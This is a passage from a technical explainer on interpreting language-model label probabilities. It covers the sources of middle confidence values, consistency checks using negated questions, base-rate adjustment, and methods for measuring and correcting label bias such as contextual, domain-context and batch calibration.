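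The tasks may explain much of this difference. Cruz and colleagues asked how likely a fact about a person was, which a model can answer from general knowledge about groups of people, whereas Müller and colleagues asked the model to judge an answer it had just written. Ma and colleagues found a similar weakness in self-judgement on mathematics. Before any extra training, the stated confidence of Qwen3-8B had an average error AUROC of 0.609, compared with 0.796 for a score computed from its token probabilities. After ordinary GRPO, these were 0.532 and 0.749. Without special confidence training, the model's token probabilities therefore identified wrong answers better than its stated confidence did, even though the probabilities were far too high.

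## What a middle value such as 60 percent means

Suppose a model labels the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and gives "true" a label probability of 0.60. Taken literally, this means that 60 percent of the probability assigned to the labels went to "true", so a program that sampled labels from these probabilities would return "true" about 60 times in 100. The number describes the model's output and does not mean that the statement is 60 percent true, because the statement is either true or false.

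A score of 60 percent can be read as a 60 percent chance that the answer is right only if there is evidence that the scores are calibrated on similar items. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, ran Jev on 18 labelling tasks and found that calibration varied greatly. The median expected calibration error was 0.157, but it was 0.063 for features of Indian English dialect and 0.538 for empathy in peer-support conversations. On the empathy task, even labels with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right only 38.3 percent of the time, which is close to chance with three labels.

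Calibration also doesn't show why a particular item got 0.60. The reason matters because it determines whether to find a better source for a missing fact or rewrite a badly worded question.

### Four sources of a middle value

A middle value may mean that informed people disagree about the item. In one example, a text says that routine screening will require emergency clinicians to feel responsible for addressing substance abuse. The claim to check is that routine screening "has no impact on substance abuse prevention". *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports that 60 of 100 people said the text contradicts the claim, 37 said it leaves the claim open, and 3 said it supports the claim. A model that gives "contradiction" 0.60 matches this split, and rereading the text is unlikely to settle the matter.

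The example comes from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels for each pair of texts. Not every split in those labels reflects informed disagreement. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) reproduces a pair in which the text says that economists tired of clever analyses and turned to data collection, and the claim is that they tired of both. Yet 45 percent of voters judged that the text supports the claim, and some of them had probably misread the text. The VariErr project, described in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), used a second round of checking to separate such errors from real disagreement on 500 ChaosNLI items.

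A middle value can also come from missing information. The statement "Kalai was born between January and June" is either true or false, but a model trained without the date can only estimate the answer from general patterns. A value near 0.5 or 0.6 would be appropriate.

However, ignorance doesn't always produce a middle value. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that small models often gave wrong answers probabilities above 0.999. In one case, nearly all the probability was on D, but five sampled replies were D, A, B, D and C. Five draws from a distribution with 0.999 on D would almost certainly all be D, so the samples must have come from different settings or from replies with other text before the letter.

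A middle value can result from an unclear question or label definition. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) tested decision models in place of the classifiers from 24 published papers. In its test on implicit hate speech, Jev gave the label "Incitement to Violence" to 85 posts, while the human annotators had given it to 150. The annotators had followed a rule that the paper did not state, and Jev took the label's name literally. Suppose a post has a 0.25 chance of fitting the literal definition and a 0.95 chance of fitting the annotators' broader one. A model that gives both definitions equal weight would return the average, 0.60.

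Finally, the value may be due to the question's wording. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) tested Jev on different versions of the same probability problem. One version might say that a collection has 800 "zors" and 200 "nifs", and another might list 40 and 10 in a table. The chance of drawing a zor is 0.8 in both. In multiple-choice format, Jev's answers to two equivalent versions differed by 0.10 on average, and the largest gap between versions of a problem averaged 0.18. A score of 0.60 might easily have been 0.50 or 0.70 with an equally good wording.

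### Why the score alone does not show the source

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the model's lack of knowledge and aleatoric uncertainty as variability in the task or data. An unclear question fits neither kind well, because the uncertainty comes from the input but the user can remove it by clarifying the question.

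*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested whether common confidence scores can handle these differences. It used 539 questions, each in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one that accepted any of several answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. Five models wrote short answers, and the study measured how well 16 scores ranked good answers above bad ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The probability of the whole answer, one of these scores, achieved 0.580 on questions with a single answer, 0.417 on those with several, and 0.438 on a mix of vague and single-answer questions.

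The two declines had opposite causes. If $N$ answers are equally good, each can get a probability of only $1/N$, so correct answers look doubtful. With vague questions, the models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one reading, and their confidence was higher than on the questions they got wrong. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) suggests this happens because a question can have several valid readings while a given model finds only one. An unclear question may therefore produce a score of 0.60 or 0.99. These tests used written answers, but the same problem can arise with labels.

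### Whether the probabilities match human disagreement

If middle values often reflect disagreement, label probabilities should resemble the spread of human votes. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested this on news sentences and on social media comments that might be hate speech. They measured the distance between the models' probabilities and the human votes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. They then repeated the measurement with all the probability on the model's top label:

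| Model | News, full probabilities | News, top label only | Comments, full probabilities | Comments, top label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.157 | 0.294 | 0.268 | 0.293 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.178 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.162 | 0.303 | 0.280 | 0.332 |

The full probabilities were closer to the votes in every case. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because even indiscriminate hedging could improve on a prediction as extreme as putting everything on one label. More convincingly, among news sentences that a model labelled "factual", a higher probability generally went with a larger share of human votes for that label. The same was true of "writer opinion", but not of "mixed". The models wrote these probabilities as numbers, so the results may not apply to probabilities read from label tokens.

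*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities from 30 open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters to compare the entropy of the models' answers with that of human answers. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the options, and is zero when one option has all of it. The correlation was generally positive but only weak to moderate, and instruction tuning weakened it. The models' internal activations reflected human uncertainty more strongly than their output probabilities did, so some of the information seems to be lost before the model answers.

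Results for emotion labels are similar. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 40 replies per model for each of 2,000 Reddit comments. The entropy of the replies correlated with the entropy of the human labels at only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a small classifier trained on the same kind of data. Each comment had only three to five annotators, so the human entropy is a rough estimate, which limits how high any correlation could be. The models followed human votes much better for gratitude, which people usually express in obvious words, than for realization. The problem may be more general, since *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) found that next-token distributions are harder to learn the more ambiguous they are.

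Training a model to reason can make its predictions match human disagreement less closely on the items that divide people most. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base. On items with sharply divided annotators, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18 percent of comparisons. On randomly chosen items they came closer in 62 percent, probably because people agree on most such items, so confident predictions tend to fit them.

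Ni and colleagues also found that asking the model for the proportion of annotators who would choose a label nearly always worked better than counting labels in ten sampled replies. A user who wants to know how people would divide should therefore ask the model for that proportion.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave seven reasoning models each other's reasoning texts for ChaosNLI items. On one part of the dataset, the choice of text explained 99 percent of the variation in accuracy. The choice of model explained 83 percent of the variation in distance from the human votes. The top label therefore depends almost entirely on the text, while the split among the labels depends mostly on the model.

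However, Chen and colleagues divided each label's logit by the sum of the logits instead of using the ordinary softmax probabilities. With logits of 20, 15 and 15, their method gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, whereas the softmax would give the first label 0.987. A softmax at a temperature of 10 led to the same conclusion, but it also flattens the probabilities, giving the first label 0.45 in this example. The finding may not hold for the much more extreme probabilities that a program normally reads.

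### Tests that separate the sources

The score doesn't identify its source, so the user has to change something and see whether the score moves. The table shows what to expect from an item that scored 0.60. These expectations follow from the definitions of the four sources, but a real item may combine several sources.

| Test | People disagree | Missing fact | Unclear question | Accident of wording |
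|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | Small change | Small change | May move if the new wording favours one reading | Moves |
| Swap the order of the labels | Small change | Small change | Small change | May move |
| Add the missing evidence | Small change | Moves towards 0 or 1 | Small change | Unpredictable |
| Specify one reading of the question | Small change | Small change | Moves | Unpredictable |
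| Offer "unknown" as a label | May move to "unknown" | Moves to "unknown" | May move to "unknown" | Unpredictable |
| Ask the negated question | About 0.40 | About 0.40 | About 0.40 if the reading stays the same | Often far from 0.40 |

The first check on a middle score should be to reword the prompt and swap the labels, because a score of 0.60 that drops to 0.35 after a harmless change isn't worth explaining further. It is better to try several rewordings, since their average score is steadier than the score from any single answer. Irrelevant cues can also flip low-confidence verdicts, which the section on label preferences covers.

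Adding evidence to the prompt is the most direct way to test whether the model lacks information. In the rodeo example from Kadavath and colleagues, adding a relevant article greatly raised the model's predicted chance of answering correctly. If the prompt already contains the full source and the score is still 0.60, a missing fact is a less likely explanation.

If a question is unclear, the user can write out each possible reading and ask the model about each one separately. In the hate speech example, the literal definition would give 0.25 and the broader one 0.95. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, describes automated versions of this test that generate several clarifications and measure how much the output varies. These automated versions need extra computation for every item, so they suit a sample of doubtful items better than a whole collection.

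An "unknown" label is less useful for telling ignorance from disagreement. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models about court opinions and included the option "Unknown/Hard to Say". The models were less certain on questions the three human annotators disagreed on, so a model may move to "unknown" either because it lacks a fact or because the matter is contested. If it doesn't move, that is weak evidence too, because models choose such options too rarely, as Kadavath and colleagues found with "none of the above".

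Comparing several models can help identify contested items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed with each other much more on texts that divided human coders. It concludes that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from ambiguity in the text or the coding instructions, rather than from a particular model's errors. Models with similar training data may still share a gap in knowledge, so agreement between them does not rule out such a gap.

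### Why a statement and its negation should add up to 1

Exactly one of "the source supports this claim" and "the source does not support this claim" is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. Suppose a model gives them 0.70 and 0.60. A program that accepts any statement with a probability above 0.5 would accept both. A person who paid $0.70 and $0.60 for bets that each return $1 if the statement is true would spend $1.30 and get back $1.

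This check requires two separate requests. Within one request, the label probabilities of "true" and "false" always add up to 1 because the program divides them by the label mass, so their sum provides no information.

Li and colleagues applied the negation rule and several others to Jev and to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. They took 100 items from ChaosNLI and 60 from PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked whether it was correct, whether it was not correct, and whether one of the other two was correct. They also asked one multiple-choice question per item about which label applied.

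| Check | Value if the rules hold | Jev | Qwen, label tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1 of the sum for a statement and its negation | 0 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both, out of 480 | 0 | 31 | 4 |
| Pairs with "no" to both, out of 480 | 0 | 1 | 196 |
| Average sum over the three labels, asked separately | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Average gap between yes-or-no and multiple-choice probabilities for a label | 0 | 0.091 | 0.131 |

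When Qwen wrote its probabilities as numbers, the average distance in the first row fell to 0.122, so part of its problem came from how the probabilities were read. Jev did better but still broke the rules. Identical requests to Jev gave slightly different answers, but this noise would explain a distance of only about 0.013.

Jev's errors were largest for middle values. When it gave a statement a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, its probabilities for the statement and the negation added up to 1.13 on average. For statements with a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9, the sum was close to 1. If Jev gives a statement 0.60, it will typically give the negation about 0.53, not 0.40. The negated question then implies a probability of 0.47 for the original statement. Averaging 0.60 and 0.47 gives 0.535, which removes most of the apparent preference for "true".

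The main cause was that Jev tended to answer yes to statements about a single label. If exactly one of three labels applies, their probabilities should average one third, but Jev's averaged 0.380, which gives the sum of 1.14 in the table. Qwen had the opposite tendency and often rejected both a statement and its negation. For example, it gave "the label is entailment" an average probability of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" only 0.42.

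A failed negation check doesn't always mean the wording is at fault. Qwen's errors tended to be larger on items that human annotators disagreed on (a correlation of 0.45), though Li and colleagues detected no such link for Jev. The researchers also used only one wording for each negation. Jev's answers to "not X" and "either Y or Z", which mean the same thing here, differed by 0.060 on average, so some of the errors may come from sensitivity to wording in general.

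Scores can pass every check without being useful. A model that gave each of three labels a probability of one third on every item would pass, but its scores would provide no information about any item. TypeSafe warns that answers to separate questions may be inconsistent with each other, so a program should not combine yes-or-no and multiple-choice probabilities in one rule.

### An "I don't know" that the labels leave out

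Dividing by the label mass can hide how much probability was on an answer outside the list, as it did with the claim about the Singapore office. Porcedda argues that something similar happens inside Jev. His dataset, Sys1Cal-v1, has 92 problems in 365 versions, and each version contains enough information to calculate the exact probability that a statement is true. Jev answered each version as a yes-or-no question, as a choice between "True" and "False", and on a ten-level scale from "Completely false" to "Completely true". The average error was 0.082 for yes-or-no questions, 0.114 for the scale, and 0.236 for the choice between "True" and "False".

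To explain the difference, Porcedda assumes that Jev divides its probability between true ($T$), uncertain ($U$) and false ($F$), and that the choice format drops the uncertain share:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{T}{T+F} = \frac{T}{1-U}$$

In a worked example, the shares are 0.400, 0.367 and 0.233. The choice format returns 0.400/0.633 = 0.632, although the estimated probability of "true" is only 0.400. If a wrong action causes a loss of 100, the expected loss from acting on "true" is 36.8 using 0.632 and 60 using 0.400, so the correction would change the decision.

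Porcedda used a fitted curve to estimate the hidden share from the ten-level answers. Using the curve to correct the choice probabilities cut their average error from 0.236 to 0.120. This supports the formula as a description of Jev's answers but, as Porcedda acknowledges, doesn't prove that Jev has a hidden "I don't know". The curve takes the uncertain share entirely from "false", so the correction can only lower the probability of "true". A preference for the label "True" could produce much the same pattern.

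Asking a yes-or-no question was also more accurate than correcting the choice. This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, in which the yes-or-no answers broke the rules of probability and the multiple-choice answers always added up to 1, because probabilities can add up to 1 and still be wrong. For a two-way decision, it is worth testing both formats on items with known answers, and adding "unknown" to the list if the input may not settle the question.

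### One close rival or many distant ones

With more than two labels, the same confidence can describe very different situations:

| Label probabilities | Lead over the nearest rival | Odds against the nearest rival | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.97 bits |
| 0.60 and eight labels at 0.05 | 0.55 | 12 to 1 | 2.17 bits |

If the scores are calibrated, the chosen label is right 60 percent of the time in both rows. But the top two labels would tie in the first row if the gap between their logits shrank by 0.41, compared with 2.48 in the second. A slight rewording is therefore more likely to change the label when another label is close behind.

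When one other label has most of the remaining probability, the user also knows which alternative to check. If a support ticket gets 0.60 for "refund" and 0.40 for "cancellation", the definitions may overlap, or the customer may want both. The user can ask a separate question about each label or clarify the boundary between them. If both labels lead to the same next step, the uncertainty between them doesn't matter. When the remaining 0.40 is spread over many labels, there is no obvious alternative to check. The model may lack information, or the item may not fit any of the labels well.

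The second row has higher entropy even though its leading label is further ahead, because entropy also depends on how many alternatives remain. A program should therefore store the full set of probabilities. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026) likewise trained a hallucination detector on full next-token distributions in *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, because the probabilities of the chosen tokens omit useful information.

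Jev rounds probabilities to two decimal places, so unlikely labels can appear to have a probability of zero. If the remaining 0.40 is spread evenly over 149 other labels, each gets 0.0027, which appears as 0.00. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* found that when Jev gave a high probability to the wrong customer intent, rounding could leave the correct intent with a probability of zero.

### The same score where hallucinations are rare

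A calibrated score can become misleading when the mix of items changes. Suppose a checker estimates the probability that a text contains a hallucination, and it is calibrated on a test set in which half the texts contain one. If it then gives 0.60 to a text from a collection in which only 5 percent contain one, that score may overstate the probability of a hallucination.

Suppose we draw 10,000 texts from each collection, and 6 percent of hallucinated texts and 4 percent of sound ones score about 0.60. The sample from the test set has 5,000 texts of each kind, so 300 hallucinated texts and 200 sound ones get this score, which means 60 percent of the texts with this score are hallucinated. The sample from the other collection has 500 hallucinated texts and 9,500 sound ones, so 30 hallucinated texts and 380 sound ones get this score, and 7.3 percent of the texts with this score are hallucinated.

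The same calculation is shorter with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{score odds} \times \frac{\text{base-rate odds in the new collection}}{\text{base-rate odds in the test set}}$$

A score of 0.60 has odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The base-rate odds are 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526 in the new collection and 1 in the test set. The new odds are therefore 1.5 × 0.0526 = 0.079, and the probability is 0.079/1.079, or about 7.3 percent. Higher scores change as well:

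| Score, calibrated where half the texts are hallucinated | Probability where 5 percent are |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 7.3% |
| 0.90 | 32.1% |
| 0.95 | 50.0% |
| 0.99 | 83.9% |

The calculation assumes that the new collection differs from the test set only in its proportion of hallucinated texts. Within each group, hallucinated and sound, scores must be distributed as they were in the test set. This fails if the test set contains crude, invented errors while the real ones are subtle, because subtle errors tend to get lower scores. Applying the formula to a checker already recalibrated on the new collection also counts the base rate twice.

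Test sets often have an artificial mix of labels. Ibrahim and Zaki, for example, used samples of at most 500 items per task, chosen to control the share of each label. Calibration measured on such a sample may not hold in a collection where one label is rare. To estimate the real base rate, a user needs to check a random sample of the new collection, including texts that the checker did not flag.

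## High scores that come from a preference for a label

A model can give a label a high probability even when the input contains nothing to classify. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) strung together random words from a collection of tweets and had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, label the result "hate" or "neutral". GPT-J gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two labels were almost equally common in the collection. With that prompt, a score of 0.95 for a real tweet would be very weak evidence that the tweet is hateful.

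This is label bias, a preference for one label regardless of the item. Unlike label bias, a false belief learned from the training text affects only statements about a particular fact. The next section covers such beliefs.

### Evidence and preference

With two labels, the log odds of "true" for an item $x$ split into two parts:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{true}\mid x)}{P(\text{false}\mid x)} = s(x) + b$$

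The term $s(x)$ depends on the item, while $b$ is the same for every item. If $b$ is 1.39, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "true" when the item gives no evidence either way. With more than two labels, each label has its own constant, and only the differences between the constants affect the probabilities.

The split is useful only if $b$ is the same for every item under a given prompt. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, list what this requires for lettered options. The probability of a letter must be proportional to the model's preference for that letter multiplied by its belief in the answer beside it. The belief must not change when the answers are reordered, and the preference must not depend on which answer has which letter. Taking logarithms then turns the product into the sum above. Correcting a whole collection with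 one constant also requires the preference to be the same for every question.

Real models meet these conditions only roughly. GPT-J's preference for "hate" disappeared when Fei and colleagues used random English words instead of words from the tweets, so the preference depends on the subject. It also seems to depend on length, because long random inputs gave the best correction for long texts and short ones for short texts. When $b$ varies in this way, a single estimate is an average, so subtracting it corrects some items too much and others too little.

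A constant preference for one label can be correct if it matches the base rate. If 80 percent of the claims in a collection are true, a model should start from odds of 4 to 1 that a claim is true. The same starting odds are biased on a collection with equal numbers of true and false claims.

### Labels shown in the prompt

Prompts for labelling tasks often include a few worked examples, and the labels on those examples can affect the model's answer. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied this in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, using film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. When most of the four examples in the prompt had the same label, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters predicted that label far too often. In another task, with 14 topics, adding one example to a prompt that had none lowered accuracy from 36.0 to 25.9 percent, because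 the model kept repeating that example's label.

The order of the examples could matter more than how many had each label. When three positive reviews were followed by a negative one, nearly 90 percent of the predictions were negative. With two examples, reversing their order lowered accuracy from 88.5 to 51.3 percent, close to guessing.

Later models have shown weaker or opposite effects. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested Llama 2 and Mistral models on 197 two-label tasks, varying the mix of labels among eight examples. Bias barely grew until one label had a single example or none. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, found that Qwen2.5 models tended to shift away from labels they had just seen, though less so as the number of examples rose from 3 to 20. Knowing the order of the examples is therefore not enough to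 tell which label a given model favors.

### Common words and associated subjects

Pretraining makes common words probable, which can raise the probability of a label that is a common word. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3 to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, and it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 labels, the frequency of a label's name on the web correlated at 0.67 with how often the model predicted it. This is only moderate evidence, since there are few labels and their names also differ in other ways. The effect is separate from label length bias, which depends on the number of tokens in a label.

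An association between a text's subject and a label can have a stronger effect. In an example from Fei and colleagues, a model labels patients "sick" or "healthy" from medical descriptions. Words typical of these descriptions appear more often near "sick" than near "healthy" in ordinary text, so even a healthy patient's description may make the model more likely to answer "sick".

The random-word experiment isolates this effect. Neither the label names nor the rest of the prompt can explain the score of 0.95 for "hate", because random English words produced no preference with the same names and prompt. Random words from a collection of film reviews produced no such preference for "positive" or "negative" either. Fei and colleagues measured the effect on each dataset as

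$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\bigl|P(y\mid \text{English words}) - P(y\mid \text{words from the dataset})\bigr|$$

If the model gives "hate" a probability of 0.50 when shown English words and 0.95 when shown words from the tweets, the difference is 0.45. On the datasets with the largest differences, GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing, whichever examples were in the prompt. On three datasets with a strong effect, GPT-3 did not consistently improve as its size increased from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

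### Option letters and positions

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions and moved all the correct answers to the same letter. A model without a preference would have kept the same accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models on MMLU, the collection of exam questions:

| Model | Original order | All correct answers at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
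| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Llama 30B preferred A, the Falcon model preferred D, and GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred C. Models of different sizes from the same family did not share a preference, even though they had the same training data. Worked examples could also change a model's preference. Llama 30B avoided C when given no examples but favoured it when given five.

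A model that prefers A may prefer the letter itself or whichever option comes first. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the letters, so that the second option might be D. They measured imbalance as the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo it hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.1 points. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen answer, the imbalance fell to 1.0, so the letter was the main cause in this model. Some other models, including Llama 30B, still had a clear preference for certain positions.

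Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias did not reduce the imbalance, which rose slightly to 6.1 points. Having the model write out its reasoning lowered the imbalance only to 4.5 points.

### A lean towards "yes" or "true"

Results from 2026 do not show that models generally prefer to agree. In the negation test of Li and colleagues, Jev accepted too many statements, while Qwen3.8-27B rejected too many. The bias can also depend on the prompt's format, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found higher values of P(True) for answers presented as the model's own. Models can also be biased against a label, as may be the case when they choose "none of the above" too rarely. A correction measured on one model and prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

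### Subtracting the preference

Suppose the true-or-false prompt gives "true" a label probability of 0.80 when the input is empty. The odds are 0.80/0.20 = 4, so $b$ is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Subtracting $b$ from the log odds of a real item is the same as dividing its odds by 4:

| Original probability of "true" | Odds | Odds divided by 4 | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 24.75 | 0.96 |
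| 0.90 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

The item at 0.90 keeps its label, but with a much lower probability. The item at 0.70 changes to "false" because it scored lower than an empty input, which means its content counted against "true".

Correcting for the same preference barely changes very high scores, lowering 0.9999 only to 0.9996. But polarized models can have much larger preferences. If the empty input gets "true" at 0.999, the correction lowers an item's score from 0.9999 to 0.91. A score that rounds to 100 percent may therefore be mostly due to preference, and measuring how much requires scoring a neutral input.

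Unlike a change of temperature, this correction can change which answers have the lowest confidence. Suppose the model answers "true" with probability 0.90 on one item and "false" with probability 0.85 on another. Dividing the odds of "true" by 4 changes the confidence to 0.69 for the first answer and 0.96 for the second. A program that sends the least confident answers to a person would then choose the first item instead of the second. The correction can therefore improve error AUROC if the estimate of $b$ is right, and worsen it if the estimate is wrong.

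Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a simple shift can describe real biases fairly well. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a high probability of "positive". Moving the threshold for "positive" from 0.50 to 0.68 made the model right 94 percent of the time, so its probabilities already separated the reviews well. They found this threshold using labelled reviews, which a user may not have. The next three procedures estimate the preference without labelled examples. The published gains come from older models, so they show how the methods behave but not how much a current model would improve.

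### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues estimated the preference with meaningless inputs:

1. Keep the instructions and worked examples, and replace the item with "N/A", with a placeholder for a masked word, and with nothing at all.
2. Average the label probabilities over these three inputs.
3. Divide each label's probability for a real item by that label's average.
4. Choose the label with the highest result.

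For a confidence score, the results also have to add up to 1, which means dividing each by their sum. In the example, the item at 0.90 gives 0.90/0.80 = 1.125 for "true" and 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 for "false", so its confidence for "true" is 1.125/1.625, or 0.69. Reif and Schwartz describe a version that applies a softmax to the two ratios instead. It chooses the same label but is unsuitable for confidence, because even an item with an original probability of 1 for "true" has ratios of 1.25 and 0, which the softmax turns into 0.78 for "true".

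Contextual calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news articles into four subjects from 43.9 to 73.9 percent without worked examples, and from 61.0 to 85.9 percent with four examples. The model had little room to improve where it was already accurate. With eight examples, its accuracy on film reviews fell from 95.6 to 95.3 percent.

The method fails when the meaningless input is not neutral. In the original experiments, accuracy on film reviews was 69.1 percent after correcting with the word "the" and 79.4 percent after correcting with "the man." Fei and colleagues found that correcting with "N/A" biased GPT-J's corrected labels towards "positive" in sentiment tasks. This is probably because the model treats "N/A" itself as slightly negative, so the correction compensates for a preference for "negative" that real reviews do not trigger.

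Contextual calibration is more likely to go wrong in tasks that compare two texts. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied a task in which the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. If both are replaced with "N/A", the model may treat the identical texts as a match. The correction then removes a preference for "match" that is absent or much smaller with real texts. In this task, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of the small version of Google's PaLM 2 from 81.2 to 56.9 percent. Checking a claim against a source also compares two texts, so pairing an empty claim with an empty source is a poor way to measure the model's preference for a label.

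### Domain-context calibration

The method of Fei and colleagues replaces "N/A" with words drawn at random from all the unlabelled texts in the collection, using as many words as an average text contains. It creates 20 of these random texts, averages their label probabilities, and divides each real item's probabilities by these averages, as in contextual calibration.

Because the random texts use the collection's vocabulary, this also corrects for associations between the subject and a label. Over 24 datasets, GPT-J's macro-F1 rose by 20 percent on average, and GPT-3's rose by 18 percent on a smaller selection. On three collections of tweets with strong associations, GPT-3's average with eight examples rose from 47.4 to 61.8, compared with 49.8 for contextual calibration.

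Random words can be a poor substitute for real text. In the question-and-answer task, the small PaLM 2 dropped from 81.2 to 65.6 percent, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to accidental connections between the random words and the worked examples. The vocabulary of a collection can also be real evidence for a label. If 90 percent of the tweets are hateful, the model is partly right to prefer "hate" given their words, but the procedure removes the correct part of that preference too.

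### Batch calibration

Zhou and colleagues use real, unlabelled items instead of artificial inputs. They run the model on a batch of these items, average each label's score over the batch, and subtract that average from the label's score for every item. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so subtracting is equivalent to dividing probabilities. The method needs no extra requests, and about ten items were enough for a good estimate.

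The table compares the accuracy of the small PaLM 2 with each method, using one worked example per label:

| Task | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.6% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 84.0% | 87.1% | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| Average of 13 tasks | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |

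All three methods helped on the first two tasks, but only batch calibration raised the average. In the large PaLM 2, contextual calibration also raised the average, but batch calibration again did best, raising it from 75.2 percent without correction to 81.1 percent.

The weakness of this correction is that it subtracts the batch's average log odds from each item's, which makes the new average zero. This is reasonable if about half the items belong to each label. Suppose instead that a batch has five true claims, to which the model gives "true" probabilities of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. Their log odds average 3.00, equivalent to a probability of 0.95. After the subtraction, the first three claims have negative log odds, so their correct "true" labels change to "false".

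This is a serious limitation for finding hallucinations, because most sentences in a typical batch may be sound. If only 5 percent contain a hallucination, forcing the average to zero would flag many sound sentences. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that multiplies the subtracted average by an adjustable strength, where 0 leaves the scores unchanged and 1 applies the full correction. Using labelled items to choose the strength raised average accuracy only from 74.3 to 75.3 percent, but accuracy on one three-label task rose from 75.0 to 83.9 percent.

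### Swapping the options

For lettered options, the model's answers in different orders can reveal its preference. Suppose a prompt lists "A. True" and "B. False", and the model gives A a probability of 0.90. With the two options swapped, it gives A 0.64. The odds of A are 9 in the first case and 1.78 in the second. If the model's belief favours "true", it raises the first figure and lowers the second by the same factor, so multiplying them cancels the belief:

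$$\sqrt{9 \times 1.78} = 4$$

The preference for A is therefore 4 to 1. Dividing the original odds of 9 by 4 gives "true" a probability of 0.69, the same as with the empty input above. A simpler method averages the two probabilities of "true", 0.90 and 0.36, which gives 0.63.

Zheng and colleagues used a more general form of this calculation for questions with up to five options. They asked a small share of the questions with the options in several orders, averaged the estimated preferences, and applied the average to the other questions. Estimates from 2 percent of the questions were similar to those from 20 percent. The estimates also worked fairly well on other subjects, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. The correction mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence.

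Swapping the answer options controls for a model's preference for a letter or position, but not for a word. If the model favours the word "true" wherever it appears, that preference remains after the swap and looks like a belief that the statement is true.

### Measuring the bias that remains

Better accuracy after a correction does not prove that the bias is gone. Reif and Schwartz therefore measured bias directly in ten models, on 279 tasks. Their first measure compares the average label probabilities with an even split over the label set $L$:

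$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in L}\left|\bar p(y) - \frac{1}{|L|}\right|$$

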